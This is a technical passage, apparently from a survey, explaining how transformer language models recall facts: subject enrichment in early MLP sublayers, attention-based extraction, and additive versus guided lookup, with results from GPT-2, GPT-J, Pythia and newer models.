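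In GPT-2, restoration at the last relation token raised the probability by 2.23 percentage points, averaged over layers. At every other position the gain was 0.06 points or less. The contrast was larger in GPT-J, at 3.15 points against 0.06. In the prompt "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is", restoration has a large effect at "is" and almost none at the phrase that states the relation. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model works out the relation mainly at the last relation token, from the early to the middle-late layers.

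However, the last relation token in these prompts is also the last position. A sublayer output restored there goes directly into the vector that produces the prediction, while one restored at "tongue" still has to pass through attention. The noise had also damaged "is", so part of the gain may come from repairing that token. The result doesn't show that the model can ignore the earlier relation tokens, and the blocking experiments show that it needs them. The contrast is much weaker in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, where restoration at the last position gained only 0.06 points, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 elsewhere.

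Liu and colleagues' second experiment gives more detail about timing. For each relation, they collected 200 possible answers from the database Wikidata, such as a list of languages for "is a native speaker of". They used vocabulary projection to read the vector at the last position in every layer, and counted how many of the 50 highest-ranked words were on the list. In GPT-2, that share rose from the first layer to about layer 36 and then levelled off. For "Evan Dimas Darmono is a native speaker of", the ten highest-ranked words at layer 15 included "native", "color" and "flu" as well as "English". At layer 35 they included "English", "Arabic", "Sanskrit", "Hindi" and "Italian".

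A build-up that lasts until layer 36 is compatible with a relation that arrives in the early layers, because the two experiments measure different things. Blocking edges shows when the last position needs information from the relation tokens, while the projections show what the model has computed from that information by a given layer. When Liu and colleagues cancelled the MLP sublayers at the last position, the share of relation-related words fell much more than when they cancelled the attention sublayers. MLP sublayers don't move information between positions, so this result fits a relation that arrives early and then takes many layers to become a set of candidate answers.

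The later part of the rise is harder to attribute to the relation, because it overlaps with the layers in which information from the subject reaches the prediction. The lists of 200 included 68% of the correct answers for GPT-2 and 83% for GPT-J, so attention that extracts the correct answer from the subject would also raise the count. For "Hersekzade Ahmed Pasha is affiliated with the religion", the highest-ranked words at layer 37 include "Islam" and "Islamic", but also "Ahmad", which almost certainly comes from the name.

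Liu and colleagues also tested their account by editing facts. They changed the weights of the MLP sublayer at layer 36 of GPT-2 so that the vector at the last position would lead to a new answer. ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues, makes its edit at the last subject token and often changes unrelated facts about the same subject. In tests on these unrelated facts, the model still preferred the original answer to the inserted one 41.1% of the time after a ROME edit and 78.5% of the time after an edit at the last position.

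The side effects then appeared in other subjects. Without an extra term in the method to protect them, the model preferred the original answer in only 35.1% of tests on other subjects with the same relation, down from 78.6% before any edit. The input to this MLP sublayer apparently distinguishes relations better than subjects, even though information from the subject should mostly have reached the last position by layer 36. But editing is weak evidence about where a model keeps its information because, as Geva and colleagues point out, Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that an edit can change a fact even when it targets weights outside the layers where tracing locates it.

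## What does the subject's last token hold by the time it is read?

In "Beats Music is owned by", the vector at "Music" can't depend on the relation, because the relation comes later in the sentence. If the vector already contains "Apple", it presumably contains other facts about Beats Music too. Geva and colleagues call this build-up of attributes subject enrichment. They found that it occurs and that the early MLP sublayers produce most of it.

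### Reading words out of the subject vector

Geva and colleagues applied vocabulary projection to the vector at the last subject token in different layers. For "Mark Messier", a former ice hockey player, the highest-ranked words include:

| Model | Layer | Words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 25 | Jr, Sr, era, senior, Clarence, final, stars |
| GPT-2 | 35 | Hockey, NHL, Rangers, Canucks, Islanders, Leafs, Oilers |
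| GPT-2 | 40 | NHL, Hockey, Canucks, retired, Toronto, jersey, Oilers |
| GPT-J | 13 | Jr, Archives, ice, ring, International, Jersey |
| GPT-J | 17 | hockey, NHL, ice, Canadian, Canada, Toronto |
| GPT-J | 22 | NHL, National, hockey, Foundation, Award, career |

To measure this over many subjects, they defined the attributes rate. For each subject $s$, they retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs with a keyword search and kept those that contained the exact name in the text or a title, which left between 50 and 60 on average. They split these paragraphs into tokens and removed duplicates, common words and tokens of fewer than three characters. The remaining set $A_s$ had about 1,150 tokens for GPT-2 and 1,070 for GPT-J. If $T$ is the set of the 50 highest-ranked tokens in a projection, then

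$$\text{attributes rate} = 100\% \times \frac{|T \cap A_s|}{|T|}$$

The rate at the last subject token rises through the layers to nearly 50% in both models. In the middle and upper layers, it is much higher than at the first subject token, the token after the subject or the last position. Fifty tokens picked at random from the vocabulary would have a rate of a little over 2%.

Some of these words could come from the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. The average of a subject's embeddings has an attributes rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. Averaging may obscure what the individual tokens contain, so Geva and colleagues also measured the highest-scoring token of each subject, which had a rate of 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J. The embedding of a distinctive surname evidently encodes a fair number of related words, but the layers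 add many more.

### How far to trust the measure

Vocabulary projection is least reliable in early layers, so the rate could rise simply because later vectors are easier to read. Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole trend, since the rate is low at the embeddings and still increases in the last few layers, where the projection is more reliable. The increase in the last layers is the stronger evidence, because the rate would also start low if the projection missed information already in the embeddings.

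The word set is also loose, because a token counts if it occurs anywhere in the retrieved paragraphs, whether or not it is true of the subject. Messier played for the Rangers, the Canucks and the Oilers, but never for the Islanders or the Maple Leafs. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's words at layer 40 include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Buddhist", "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The vector's words are clearly on the right topic, but a high rate doesn't show that they are correct attributes.

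Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, make the opposite criticism, that exact matching misses words with the right meaning. They count a token if a separate language model rates it as similar enough to any word in the set. This catches synonyms but further widens an already loose set.

Comparing with words associated with a different subject is a better control. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for the outputs of MLP sublayers at the subject in five models, including the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The outputs favoured attributes of their own subject over those of another, so enrichment doesn't consist only of frequent words that would match any subject.

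Their study also shows why related words in a vector need not affect the answer. They put irrelevant sentences such as "Computers are useful" in front of prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". The MLP sublayers enriched the irrelevant words too, so enrichment seems to happen whether or not the result is useful. But the middle-layer attention heads that read the answer from helpful context attended little to the irrelevant words.

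The attributes rate can also miss the answer, because it covers only the 50 top-ranked tokens. Geva and colleagues report that when attention brings the answer to the last position, the answer's rank in the subject vector averages about 1,000.

### Which sublayers write the attributes

An MLP sublayer's output is a sum over its neurons. With $h$ for the sublayer's input at one position,

$$m = \sum_j \sigma(u_j \cdot h)\, v_j$$

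Each neuron $j$ compares the input with a stored vector $u_j$, passes the result through a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and adds another stored vector $v_j$, scaled by the output of $\sigma$, to the token's vector. In an idealised example from *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026), one neuron responds when "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together and adds "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" to that vector.

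Geva and colleagues tested how much whole sublayers contribute in GPT-2 by setting the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in ten consecutive layers and measuring the attributes rate at layer 40. They then did the same with attention. Zeroing the early MLP sublayers cut the rate by about 88% on average, so a rate of 45% would fall to about 5%. Zeroing attention sublayers cut it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed a similar pattern. Choe and colleagues confirmed that early MLP sublayers are important in GPT models but found that early attention matters more in Qwen models.

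This experiment doesn't show whether the early sublayers write the attributes themselves or only identify the subject, leaving later sublayers to add the attributes, because all the layers between layer 10 and layer 40 receive a damaged input. The projections for "Mark Messier" would fit the second explanation, since no hockey words appear among the top words at layer 25.

Kukreja and colleagues also caution that deleting a sublayer's entire output doesn't isolate the associations in it. In their tests, deleting MLP outputs at the subject lowered the score of the right answer. For early layers, the drop persisted when they replaced the outputs instead of deleting them, so it wasn't just a side effect of setting them to zero. But the outputs may contain other things the model needs.

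For more direct evidence, Geva and colleagues looked at the neurons that contributed most in each of the first 20 layers of GPT-2. For the composer Leonard Bernstein, a neuron in layer 4 promotes "violin", "opera", "composer" and "Orchestra". For "Beats Music", a neuron in layer 20 promotes "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS", so "Apple" can enter the vector at "Music" without help from the relation. But this neuron also promotes "Technology", "cloud" and "software", so it may respond to technology companies in general rather than to who owns Beats Music. Geva and colleagues picked such examples by hand and did not measure how common they are.

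### Does the model need the enriched vector?

If the last position needed only the subject's identity, an early vector at "Music" might work as well as a late one. Geva and colleagues tested this with a form of activation patching. They saved the subject vectors from an early layer (0, 1, 5, 10 or 20) and used them in place of the current ones as input to the attention sublayers of all later layers. For example, the attention sublayer at layer 30 would read the "Music" vector from layer 5. They counted how often the attention output at the last position still had the model's answer as its top word.

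With early subject vectors, this extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Attention in the upper layers doesn't normally receive such early vectors, so the mismatch alone could explain some of the drop. The same replacement at the other positions, which partly controls for this, had a weaker effect. With layer-1 vectors at the non-subject positions, attention delivered the answer for 59% of the prompts, compared with 68% in the unmodified model.

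With raw embeddings at those positions, the figure was only 5%. The first layer makes an enormous difference everywhere, so the layer 0 results are weak evidence about enrichment in particular. The later layers are more informative, and there the subject depends on further processing while the other tokens mostly don't. The loss is only partial, so attention can extract some attributes from vectors with little enrichment.

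### Looking up an athlete's sport

*Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts by Nanda, Rajamanoharan, Kramár and Shah of Google DeepMind, examined enrichment neuron by neuron for one kind of fact. They had Pythia 2.8B, a model with 32 layers, complete prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. They kept only the athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

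The model has to respond to the combination of tokens in a name, because the individual tokens usually don't determine the sport. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball, but it doesn't follow that someone called Michael Duncan does.

The Google DeepMind team passed the vector through the weights of an attention head in layer 16 that brings the sport to the last position, before projecting it onto the vocabulary. They then checked which of the three sports scored highest. By layer 6, this gave the right sport for about 90% of the athletes. It worked almost as well when the model received only the athlete's name, so the look-up doesn't depend on a question about sport.

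The team could then simplify the early layers. Attention in the first two layers combines the parts of the name at its last token, and the MLP sublayers of the next five look up the sport. Replacing all later attention outputs with averages did little harm. For two-token names, the five MLP sublayers identified the sport with 86% accuracy when their input was the sum of one vector for each token. This test doesn't rely on loosely related words, and it confirms the role that Geva and colleagues gave to early MLP sublayers.

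Vocabulary projection also seems to detect attributes late. In Pythia, an athlete's sport is readable a fifth of the way through the network, whereas the GPT-2 projections for "Mark Messier" show no hockey words halfway through. The comparison is rough because the models and athletes differ. But an attribute can evidently be present in a form that one attention head converts into the right word, long before the output layer ranks that word highly.

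How the five sublayers perform the look-up remained unclear. The Google DeepMind team tested two explanations, both in a deliberately strong form:

- In single-step look-up, individual neurons recognise a full name and write every fact about that person at once. The sublayers would then work in parallel, but cutting the connections between them made the predictions significantly worse. The same neurons should also matter for all facts about a person. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, there was almost no such overlap, except between the years of his NBA draft and his Olympic appearance.
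- In hash and look-up, the first sublayers give each name an arbitrary code unlike that of any other name, and later ones translate the code into a sport. The sport should then be unreadable until the translation starts. In fact, the accuracy of a simple classifier improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, although it rose most between layers 4 and 5. A weaker version of this explanation may still be right, but the team found it very hard to test.

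They did find one neuron in layer 5 that responds more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes. Replacing its activation with an average raised the model's prediction error for baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also seemed to respond to unrelated text, such as "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links". The team concluded that they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the look-up, although they had established where it happens and ruled out two simple mechanisms.

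### How the vector for a name takes shape

Later work supports the first step, in which attention combines the pieces of a name. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split ordinary English words in two, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", and traced how Llama 2 7B reassembled them. They copied only the second attention sublayer's output from a run on "po|or" into a run on "err|or". The final vector then resembled the one for "poor" instead of the one for "error".

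Over thousands of such pairs, this replacement closed 53% of the gap between the two words. When the words shared their first piece and differed in the second, replacing the attention output made almost no difference, while replacing the MLP output of the same layer closed 53% of the gap. Attention thus delivers the earlier piece, and the MLP sublayer combines it with the piece already there. Busigin and Pinter found the same pattern in twelve models. The process took one to five layers in most of them, and five to ten in those that, like GPT-2, learn a separate vector for each position in the text.

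They used only words that also exist as single tokens, which rules out most names. But a similar combination appears in factual recall, even in a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that restoring the first attention sublayer recovered 24% of the subject's effect on the answer, restoring the next eight MLP sublayers recovered 78%, and restoring both recovered 94%.

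The last token may not retain the whole name. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) trained a short prompt vector that makes a model write out a name from the vector at the name's last token. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. Phi-2 reproduced 64% from the last token's vector alone and 93% when it could also see the original text, so it could often find a name in the text that the vector didn't fully specify.

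Rare names were the hardest to recover, and the wrong answers were often closely related to the right ones. For instance, "Rangoon" became "Yangon", another name for the same city, and "Roberto Mancini" became "Carlo Mazzone", another Italian football manager. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a name made the name easier to recover but a related fact, such as a landmark's country, harder to predict. The last token is therefore a better place to look for a subject's attributes than for its spelling.

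Whether a single neuron can identify a subject seems to depend on the model. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for the MLP neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced a recall score for facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

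Yona and colleagues then replaced the names in questions with "X" and activated the matching neuron at that position. A correct answer was among the five most likely next tokens for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. These results probably overstate the neurons' role somewhat. A factor of −3 reverses a neuron's output instead of just removing it, and the researchers chose the best activation strength for each entity separately. Some of the neurons may also respond to words more than to entities, since Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share one.

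In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, only 40 of the 200 neurons passed the first test, and five of those 40 passed the second. Even in Qwen, a neuron that identifies Obama does not necessarily store the facts about him. Yona and colleagues describe it as an access point to circuits spread across the network, which is compatible with the failure of single-step look-up in *Fact Finding*.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked instead which layers have to process a name before the model can give the right answer. They illustrate their method with "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". First they find the earliest layer (layer 9 here) after which they can freeze the vectors at her name, so that all later layers receive the same version, and still get the answer "German". Then they skip as many of the earlier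 layers as possible. In the illustration, the initial vectors go straight into layer 4, and its output goes straight into layer 8, while the skipped layers process "Bill Gates" instead. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts required several layers, often with gaps between them, and the last necessary layer was usually in the early to middle part of the network. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that led to the same answer, typically longer and deeper than the first. So even when blocking or cancelling some layers destroys an attribute, other layers might also have been able to supply it.

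This method doesn't rely on vocabulary projection or a word list, so it is good evidence that the subject vector is ready early. But it tests only whether the model still produces the answer. The vector at "Merkel" might contain "German", or it might identify her well enough for later components to supply the language at another position. The *Fact Finding* results are more direct because the sport itself was readable at the name, but they cover only three possible answers.

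## How is the one right attribute picked out?

By the middle layers, the vector at "Music" encodes many words connected with Beats Music, but the prompt asks only for the owner. Geva and colleagues propose a guided lookup, in which the last position already has information about the relation when attention heads draw on the subject, and the heads use that information to extract the attribute that fits. On a rival account, several components each raise the scores of some plausible words and the right word ends up with the highest total, so no component has to pick it out.

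### Extraction events

To find where the answer reaches the last position, Geva and colleagues apply vocabulary projection to the output that each attention sublayer adds there. Let $N$ be the last position, $p_N^L$ the model's final probabilities, $a_N^{\ell}$ the attention output in layer $\ell$, and $E$ the matrix that converts a vector into word scores. They compare two words:

$$t^* = \arg\max(p_N^L), \qquad t' = \arg\max(E a_N^{\ell})$$

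Layer $\ell$ has an extraction event if the top word in what attention adds to the vector at the prompt's last position matches the model's prediction. For "Beats Music is owned by", this happens at layer 30 if the top word in attention's addition at "by" is "Apple". The extraction rate is the share of prompts with an event in at least one layer.

Attention had an extraction rate of 68.2% in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J, while the rates for MLP sublayers were much lower, at 31.3% and 41%. Attention extraction events occurred in about two layers per prompt on average. In GPT-2, they occurred in the same upper layers where the prediction depends on direct access to the subject.

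An MLP event may just repeat an answer that attention has already delivered. For GPT-2, Geva and colleagues report that an attention event came before the MLP event in 17.4% of cases, and that there was no attention event in another 10.2%. These figures add up to 27.6%, close to 31.3%, so they are probably shares of all prompts. If so, more than half of the MLP events followed an attention event. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) avoids counting such repeats by counting only the first layer in which the answer appears.

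Attention doesn't dominate in every model. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) found that MLP sublayers in two multilingual models, XGLM and EuroLLM, extracted the answer without an earlier attention event in most languages. In English, the models still extracted it mainly through attention.

The answer ranks only about 1,000th on average in the subject vector, so extraction does more than copy the top word. But a few very poor ranks can skew an average, and an attention head may be able to read an answer that the output layer can't, as with the athletes' sports in *Fact Finding*. The jump in rank therefore doesn't measure how much the heads contribute to picking out the answer.

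### Which positions the answer comes from

Geva and colleagues measured the extraction rate again while blocking the last position's attention to various tokens:

| Blocked tokens | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| All subject tokens | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| All non-subject tokens, including the last position | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| All non-subject tokens except the last position | 42.1% | 44.4% |
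| The last subject token | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| The last position | 39.4% | 46.7% |
| All except the last subject token and the last position | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| All except the first token | 0% | 0% |

In GPT-2, leaving only the last subject token and the last position visible gives a rate of 44.4%, higher than blocking all subject tokens or all non-subject tokens does. Geva and colleagues conclude that the critical information is centred at these two positions.

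The GPT-J results support this less well. With only those two positions visible, the rate is 34.8%, well below the 45.6% that remains after blocking all non-subject tokens. Making the earlier subject tokens visible as well raises the rate to 44.4%. In GPT-2, the same change lowers it slightly, from 44.4% to 42.1%. The last position in GPT-J therefore seems to benefit from direct access to the earlier subject tokens.

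However, it may not be reading facts from these tokens, because they often include the first position, and blocking that position distorts the results. The first token can't supply the answer alone, since the rate is zero when only that token is visible, but blocking it may still interfere with what the heads read from other positions.

The claim that two positions suffice is therefore only partly true. The two positions preserve about two-thirds of the normal extraction rate in GPT-2 and less than half in GPT-J. The last subject token matters in both models, because blocking it alone lowers the rate by 31 percentage points in GPT-2 and 36 in GPT-J.

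The rate is still about 30% when the last position can't attend to the subject at all. Some information about the subject may arrive through the tokens in between. The relation alone may also sometimes be enough for a good guess, for example when the prompt is about someone's native language and the answer is a common one.

### Attention heads as word-to-word maps

A head's value and output matrices combine into one fixed matrix, $W_{VO}$, which determines what the head adds when it reads a given vector. To interpret this matrix, Geva and colleagues translate it into words. If $e_s$ and $e_t$ are the embeddings of words $s$ and $t$, then

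$$G_{st} = e_s^{\top} W_{VO}\, e_t$$

estimates how much the head raises the score of $t$ when it attends to $s$. For one head in layer 37 of GPT-2, the words with the highest values for "iPod" include "Macintosh", "Apple" and "MacBook". So if the last position attends to "iPod" through this head, the head can promote "Apple" even if no MLP sublayer has added it to the subject vector.

For each extraction event, Geva and colleagues checked whether some head had the answer among its top ten words for any of the subject's tokens. This was true of 30.2% of the events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. The GPT-2 mappings came from 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least 10% of the prompts. Geva and colleagues call these heads "knowledge hubs" because their strongest mappings include hundreds of associations, such as "Koreans" to "Seoul" and "Chicago"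 to "Illinois".

Some of these mappings rely on clues in a name rather than facts about the individual. For example, one head links "van" to "Amsterdam", which gives the right answer for Philippus van Limborch but would suggest the same city for many other people with Dutch names.

The method is approximate because $G$ describes what a head would do with a word's initial embedding, but in a real run the head reads a vector that many layers have already changed. The head may extract facts that don't appear in $G$, and some mappings in $G$ may never affect an answer. The 30.2% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many answers come from facts stored in attention heads.

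Elhelo and Geva (2024, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*) tested such maps against the heads' behavior. They scored each head in six models by how many word pairs of a given relation, such as France and Paris, its matrix contains. They then ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked which words the heads promoted. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two measures correlated at 0.85 for capitals but below 0.5 for products and their companies, the relation most similar to our Beats Music example.

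They also set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero. In one model, removing the country-to-capital heads lowered accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%, while removing random heads lowered it only to 95%. Accuracy on control tasks barely changed. The maps can therefore identify heads that the model needs for a relation, but this doesn't show that the heads store the facts. A head could instead be converting an enriched vector for "France", which already contains information about Paris, into the word "Paris".

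### Adding up partial evidence

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) argues that models recall facts mainly by adding up independent contributions. The paper studies 106 prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", mostly in Pythia 2.8B.

Because the residual stream is a sum, so is every word's score. If we leave out normalisation, the score of word $w$ at the last position is

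$$z_w = u_w \cdot \Big( x^0 + \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_j^h\, \tilde{v}_j^h + \sum_{\ell} m^{\ell} \Big)$$

where $u_w$ is the output layer's vector for $w$, $x^0$ is the initial vector, $h$ runs over all heads in all layers, and $j$ runs over the tokens that each head reads. The formula allows researchers to calculate how much each head adds to the score of "basketball" from the subject tokens and how much from the relation tokens.

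The additive account makes a stronger claim than the formula. It requires several components that each raise the right answer's score independently, that favour different sets of words, and that overlap on the right answer, even if some of them rank another word first. Chughtai and colleagues found four kinds:

- **Subject heads** get over ten times as much of their contribution to the answer from the subject as from the relation. They extract the same attributes whatever the question is. For example, one still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from.
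- **Relation heads** have the opposite ratio. They promote many possible answers, such as a range of sports, with little regard to the subject.
- **Mixed heads** read both and fall between these limits.
- **MLP sublayers** at the last position also promote many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

The following scores are invented, but they show how such contributions could produce "Apple" for "Beats Music is owned by":

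| | Apple | headphones | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | **2.5** | 0.3 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.0 | **1.8** |
| Mixed heads | 1.6 | **1.7** | 1.2 |
| MLP sublayers | 1.4 | 0.1 | **1.7** |
| Sum | **6.5** | 4.3 | 5.0 |

"Apple" is not first in any row, but it has the highest sum. If these were the only three words, the softmax would give it a probability of 75%. Without the subject heads, "Google" would have the highest sum, 4.7 against 4.5, and the model would name the wrong company.

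The example also shows why finding an extraction event isn't enough to tell which of the two accounts is right. If all these heads are in one layer, their combined scores are 5.1 for "Apple", 4.2 for "headphones" and 3.3 for "Google". That layer has an extraction event even though none of its heads selects "Apple".

Measured values from one mixed head in Pythia show a similar effect. For the Michael Jordan prompt, the head's contribution from the relation tokens is larger for "games" (1.082) than for "basketball" (1.026). Its contribution from the subject tokens adds 0.397 to "basketball", which puts that word first in the total.

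Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP sublayers 30%. These shares exclude several components that lowered the score. Chughtai and colleagues also removed each kind's direct contribution to the output. Removing any one of these contributions raised the model's prediction error by between 11% and 714% in all eight relations for which they report results.

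The model's other high-ranking words fit the additive account as well. When the prompt asks which country the Colosseum is in, "Italy" ranks first, followed by "Albania", a country but the wrong one. "Rome", which isn't a country, also ranks near the top.

### When a sum is not enough

A sum of one term for the subject and one for the relation can't represent every set of facts. Suppose Ann was born in Paris and works in Rome, while Ben was born in Rome and works in Paris. Let $d$ be the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". In a pure sum, $d$ is a number for the person plus a number for the relation, so the four right answers require:

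$$\begin{aligned}
a_{\text{Ann}} + b_{\text{born}} &> 0 & a_{\text{Ann}} + b_{\text{works}} &< 0\\
a_{\text{Ben}} + b_{\text{born}} &< 0 & a_{\text{Ben}} + b_{\text{works}} &> 0
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the two conditions with "> 0" shows that the sum of all four numbers is positive. Adding the two with "< 0" shows that the same sum is negative. Both can't be true, so a pure sum gets at least one of the four prompts wrong. To get all four right, the model has to combine the person and the relation in some other way.

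Chughtai and colleagues' prompts don't include this problem. They cover the city, country and continent of landmarks, and the sport, league and country of athletes, but never two attributes of the same subject that are both, say, cities. The results show that models use additive evidence where it can be enough, but they don't show that models can do without a guided lookup in other cases.

One way to distinguish the accounts is to keep the subject, change the relation and measure what the heads read from the subject. The result changes in a guided lookup but not in a pure sum. If the subject comes before the relation, its vectors can't depend on the relation, and each head's $W_{VO}$ is fixed, so the relation can change only how strongly each head attends to the subject. For example, one head might extract Ann's birthplace and another her workplace, and the relation would determine which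 head attends to her name.

### What attention alone can do

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, prove that a one-layer transformer without MLP sublayers can recall facts with a sum. In their construction, a relation head attends to the relation and adds one point to every attribute of the right type. A subject head attends to the subject and subtracts one point from every attribute that doesn't belong to it. Applied to Beats Music, the scores would be:

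| | Relation head | Subject head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Google, another owner | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| headphones, another attribute of Beats Music | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| violin, unrelated | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Neither head can identify "Apple" on its own, because the relation head doesn't distinguish between owners and the subject head doesn't distinguish between attributes of Beats Music. The facts are in the subject head's $W_{VO}$ matrix, so storing them doesn't strictly require MLP sublayers.

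The proof makes strong simplifications. It assumes that each token's vector doesn't overlap with any other, that a single token states the relation, and that the attention weights are so sharp that each head reads only the tokens it needs. It also assumes that different relations have separate sets of answers, because if birthplaces and workplaces were both cities, Ann's two cities would tie.

Vasudeva and colleagues then trained a small model of this type on artificial facts. Two of its three heads developed the predicted attention patterns, with outputs close to those in the proof. But training from a different random starting point could produce another mechanism, in which the subject head raises the subject's own attributes instead of suppressing the others.

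The same design can work when a prompt shows the relation only through examples, as in "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where the answer is "Greece". Vasudeva and colleagues call this contextual recall. The relation head attends to "Canada" and "Italy" and promotes all countries. The subject head attends to "Parthenon" and uses the same stored facts as before.

In experiments on contextual recall, a two-layer transformer that had learned the facts still had near-zero accuracy on example-based prompts. After fine-tuning on these prompts with half of the subjects, the model also succeeded with the other half. The proof suggests this happens because the model already has the facts about the remaining subjects, so fine-tuning only has to teach it a new way to infer the relation.

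*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proves that attention can also handle relations with overlapping answers. In its construction, each subject vector has a separate block for each relation's answer, and each relation has its own head that extracts only the matching block. With $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, the vectors need $6R\log N + 6\log R + 1$ entries, which grows only slowly with the number of subjects. The construction is a guided lookup and could answer all four questions about Ann and Ben.

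The model could also select the attribute after attention, in an MLP sublayer that receives the whole subject vector and keeps only the relevant part. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models in which attention was uniform and so couldn't select the attribute, and the MLP learned to do it instead. When they replaced the facts in the subject vectors with new ones, the MLP extracted many of the new answers without retraining.

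When the vectors were too short to hold all the facts, 78 to 84% of the model's errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject. These were small models trained on random facts, so the results show what transformers can learn, not what large language models do.

### Evidence for guided reading in larger models

In Pythia 2.8B, Chughtai and colleagues found only a few heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation in an interpretable way, all of them for facts about countries. They considered this mechanism relatively unimportant in their data.

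In Pythia 6.9B, by contrast, one relation head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation tokens. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every player. Information about the player must therefore have reached the relation tokens before the head attended to them.

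Fierro and colleagues copied the vector at the last position from an English prompt into a prompt in another language. They found that the copied vector determined the relation and the language of the answer, while the subject still came from the new prompt. They interpret the vector as a function that the model applies to the subject. But the model could produce the same effect by adding separate contributions, if the copied vector supplied a set of candidates and subject heads supplied the rest of the evidence.

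Changing only the relation gives more direct evidence. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, ran this test on four models with seven to eight billion parameters, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They measured how attention to the last subject token was distributed among the heads of each layer. In every layer of all four models, changing the relation altered this distribution more than changing the year did.

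They then selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject depended most on the relation rather than the year, and removed only what these heads read from the last subject token. On prompts they hadn't used for the selection, this changed the model's top answer in 52 to 67% of cases. Removing contributions of similar size from random heads in the same layers changed it in 8 to 12%.

This is good evidence that relation-sensitive heads matter, but weaker evidence that their sensitivity to the relation selects the answer, because the experiment removed everything these heads read from the subject token, not just the part that depends on the relation. A more precise test would replace the heads' attention weights with those from a prompt with a different relation and check whether the model then outputs the attribute for that relation.

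Niwa and colleagues also found additive effects in the same models. They blocked attention to the year from every later position except the subject tokens, the last position, or both. They then measured how much the open routes helped the right answer beat one from another year. In three of the models, the separate gains added up to within 5% of the gain with both routes open. In the fourth, they fell 7% short. So a model can change how it processes the subject according to the relation and still add up evidence about the year from separate routes.

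## Does the account of recall hold for other models and harder questions?

Geva and colleagues developed their account of factual recall on GPT-2 and GPT-J, using short English statements that the model completes with one fact. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a version of it as the canonical picture. Researchers can test four of its claims in other models: information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject, the last subject token holds the important information about the subject, early MLP sublayers add that information, and attention in later layers extracts the answer.

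### Relation first, subject later

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the order of relation and subject with activation patching instead of blocking edges. It copied the vector at the last position of one prompt into the same position and layer of another. Suppose the receiving prompt asks for the capital of France. If a vector from a prompt about the language of France changes the answer to "French", the vector controls the relation. If a vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan changes the answer to "Tokyo", it also controls which subject the answer is about.

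The table gives the first layer at which each kind of switch succeeded in more than 40% of cases, at two tested layers in a row:

| Model | Layers in the model | Relation switches | Subject switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

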